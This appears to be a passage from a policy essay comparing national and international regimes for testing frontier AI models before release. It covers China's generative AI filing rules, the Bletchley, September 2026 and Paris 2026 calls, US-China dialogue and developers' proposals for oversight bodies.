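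The committee suggested that companies that train abroad, which include all the current leaders, could meet the Australian requirements through the network of government AI safety institutes. If the British institute had already evaluated Plover, Larkfield might not need to repeat the evaluation in Canberra. This resembles the mutual acceptance of data on chemicals, and it would save Larkfield time and Australia money. Australia would also be relying on tests that other countries' taxpayers had paid for.

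If Australia accepted its partners' evaluations regardless of length, it would inherit their problems, including the short and sometimes delayed access that Britain's institute gets to new models. It could instead recognise only evaluations that lasted at least, say, twenty working days. Larkfield would then have to give the British institute more time or arrange a separate test for Australia. A small country could therefore add to the pressure for a minimum testing period without running many tests itself.

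Other governments would have to agree to share their results, though, and an institute that keeps its findings secret could offer Australia little more than assurances. The committee also heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off even close allies' access to advanced models. A country worried about losing access may hesitate to refuse a model.

### China's tests before public release

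China acted earlier than any of these governments. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this rule broadly to chatbots and similar services for the public. The company applies through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office registers it.

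A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, describes the company's own tests. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

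The company must meet this pass-or-fail standard, and then officials review the application. The rules set no minimum testing period and no deadline for the review. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot opened to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect, but Baidu had been running it by invitation since March. Later applicants have commonly needed several months. A company with a strong test result still can't predict when it will be able to launch, just as a seed company can't predict when China will approve a GM crop.

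The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public there. A Chinese developer that only publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on a foreign website therefore doesn't appear to need to file anything to do so. If it also runs a chatbot in mainland China, it has to register the chatbot, but people abroad can download the weights without the safeguards that the registered service adds. The measures protect Chinese users, or at least control what they see, and give much less protection to anyone else.

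China has kept its rule and made it more formal, after softening the April 2023 draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Yet no other government appears to have publicly presented its AI law as a copy of China's.

Even a democratic government that likes the idea of testing before release can't easily borrow China's test, because it begins with loyalty to China's political values. A government that censors its own internet might borrow it, but would have to replace the questions and would have little reason to say where it got the idea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so no American developer has adapted to the filing rule and then asked its own government for something similar. Foreign officials also can't learn much from the results, because the Chinese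 regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered but not the dangers it found or the applications it rejected.

Foreign officials can see that Chinese developers released some of the world's best open models while the rule was in force, so a check before public release needn't cripple an industry. This is weak evidence about a sixty-day minimum, because a developer that can publish its weights abroad can reach part of its market without waiting.

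Chinese leaders have also called for restraint by everyone. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, Xi Jinping proposed testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk. He also insisted on each country's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. China came closest to matching another country's restraint in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want. China did not offer in any of these statements to adopt a testing rule if another country did, so they can't reassure a government that fears acting alone.

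### From Bletchley to the September call

Four attempts at cooperation since 2023 have involved very different groups.

| | Took part | Notable absentees | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading developers | China | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | None yet; a possible international institution |
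| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Everyone else | None; a channel for reporting incidents |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six or nine governments, and nine or ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | None; a promise to publish some results |

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments and companies agreed to test new frontier models together before and after release. Governments would help ensure that someone outside the company tested the models, share results "where relevant", and work towards common standards "in due course". The agreement set no testing period, and no company promised to delay a launch. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, but wasn't part of the testing plan.

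The plan did lead to more testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and other countries set up their own. The UK government announced that sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had promised at a second summit in Seoul the next year not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Governments at the summit also planned to share evaluation data and make their testing guidelines compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

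But the arrangement depended on continued goodwill, especially from the United States. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, promised at Bletchley that the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep", yet less than three years later the White House was asking developers to make the British wait.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the next attempt at a joint rule on 21 September 2026, after that summer's escapes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

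The signatories called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They didn't say how long testing should take. They addressed this demand to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. They asked governments only for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and wider access to expertise, and signing didn't commit any leader to pass a law.

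The signatories suggested that UN members explore an international institution to set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime.

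The civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch objected that such negotiations take years, while companies carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws. His point applies most to the European Commission, which signed the call seven weeks after gaining the power to fine developers itself. It applies less to Kenya or Iceland, which have no such law and can do little to influence a developer except through a group.

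Australia announced its plan seven weeks after signing the call for mandatory testing. It had been working on standards since July, so the call can't have started the process. But a country that has publicly asked for mandatory testing would look foolish if it left testing out of its own law.

### Washington and Beijing

The day before the call, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). After Trump and Xi met that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it a dialogue on AI. The two sides were to hold another exchange by November.

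The United States and China agreed to a hotline but not to a joint testing period. Trump had vowed days earlier that he wouldn't allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, so a joint delay was unlikely. Still, their developers would gain the most from each other's restraint, and neither country had joined the September call. In the RAND model of a race, each country can sustain restraint only if it can see what the other is doing. A hotline doesn't let them see this, because each side chooses what to report. But if the American government heard of an escape from a Chinese laboratory within a day, it might be less inclined to assume the worst, and both countries would have a record of how honest the other had been.

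### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The resulting Paris call is the only one of the three 2026 efforts that companies signed alongside governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it.

It isn't clear how many governments signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch may have listed participants by mistake. But the Dutch text also mentions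 verification where the Canadian one doesn't, and the Canadian page says the list is still being updated. So the three may have joined a slightly later version, although the press still counted six governments that evening.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part but didn't sign. Most of the September signatories, including Germany and Australia, aren't on either list.

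The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Leaders had called in September for mandatory testing before release, but the wording they and the companies signed in Paris would let a developer keep giving evaluators only a few days.

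The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable and no penalties. BetaKit doubted how effective the commitments would be without the United States and China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states might take different approaches to overseeing models, so she may not have expected a common rule.

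The signatories' most useful promise may be to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test methods and results. Nobody has yet agreed to include how long the evaluators had for each test. If the entries did include this, governments could see whether longer tests find more faults and choose a minimum testing period based on evidence, as the drug regulators tried to do when they compared six-month and twelve-month dog studies.

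### A British agreement or an American-led forum

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not join the September call. He wants to broker a global agreement himself in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), he prefers to develop safety standards there. This makes some sense, because all six notable absentees from the call belong to the G20. But the group works by consensus, so the United States could block anything stronger than the voluntary arrangements it already has.

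Burnham would also be asking other countries to do something Britain hasn't done. Its institute still relies on companies to cooperate. A committee of MPs wants a law that would require safety assessments before release and let a new regulator delay or prohibit a launch, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants an international convention to follow. If Britain passed such a law first, it could offer the G20 a working example. It could also make a matching offer.

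The heads of the three leading American developers have proposed bodies of their own, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared these proposals in the summer of 2026. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, and in September he asked the UN Security Council for common global testing standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of market access.

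Sam Altman of OpenAI has the most explicitly international proposal. Like Støre, he takes the IAEA as his model, but he wants a forum led by the United States rather than one set up through the UN. It would certify countries and companies that met its safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. A country that refused to test would lose access to the best American models, which would discourage free riding. This could work on a country such as Australia, which has no frontier model. It would have much less effect on China, or on any country content to use Chinese open models.

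Critics feared, without quoting figures, that certification would favour the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff for it. Altman's proposal would also worry other governments, because the United States would lead the body that judged whether their companies' models were safe, and US developers would have the most to gain from its decisions. Before joining, a cautious government would want to know how long the forum's tests lasted and whether it could see the results. The United States doesn't yet publish the length or results of its own reviews.
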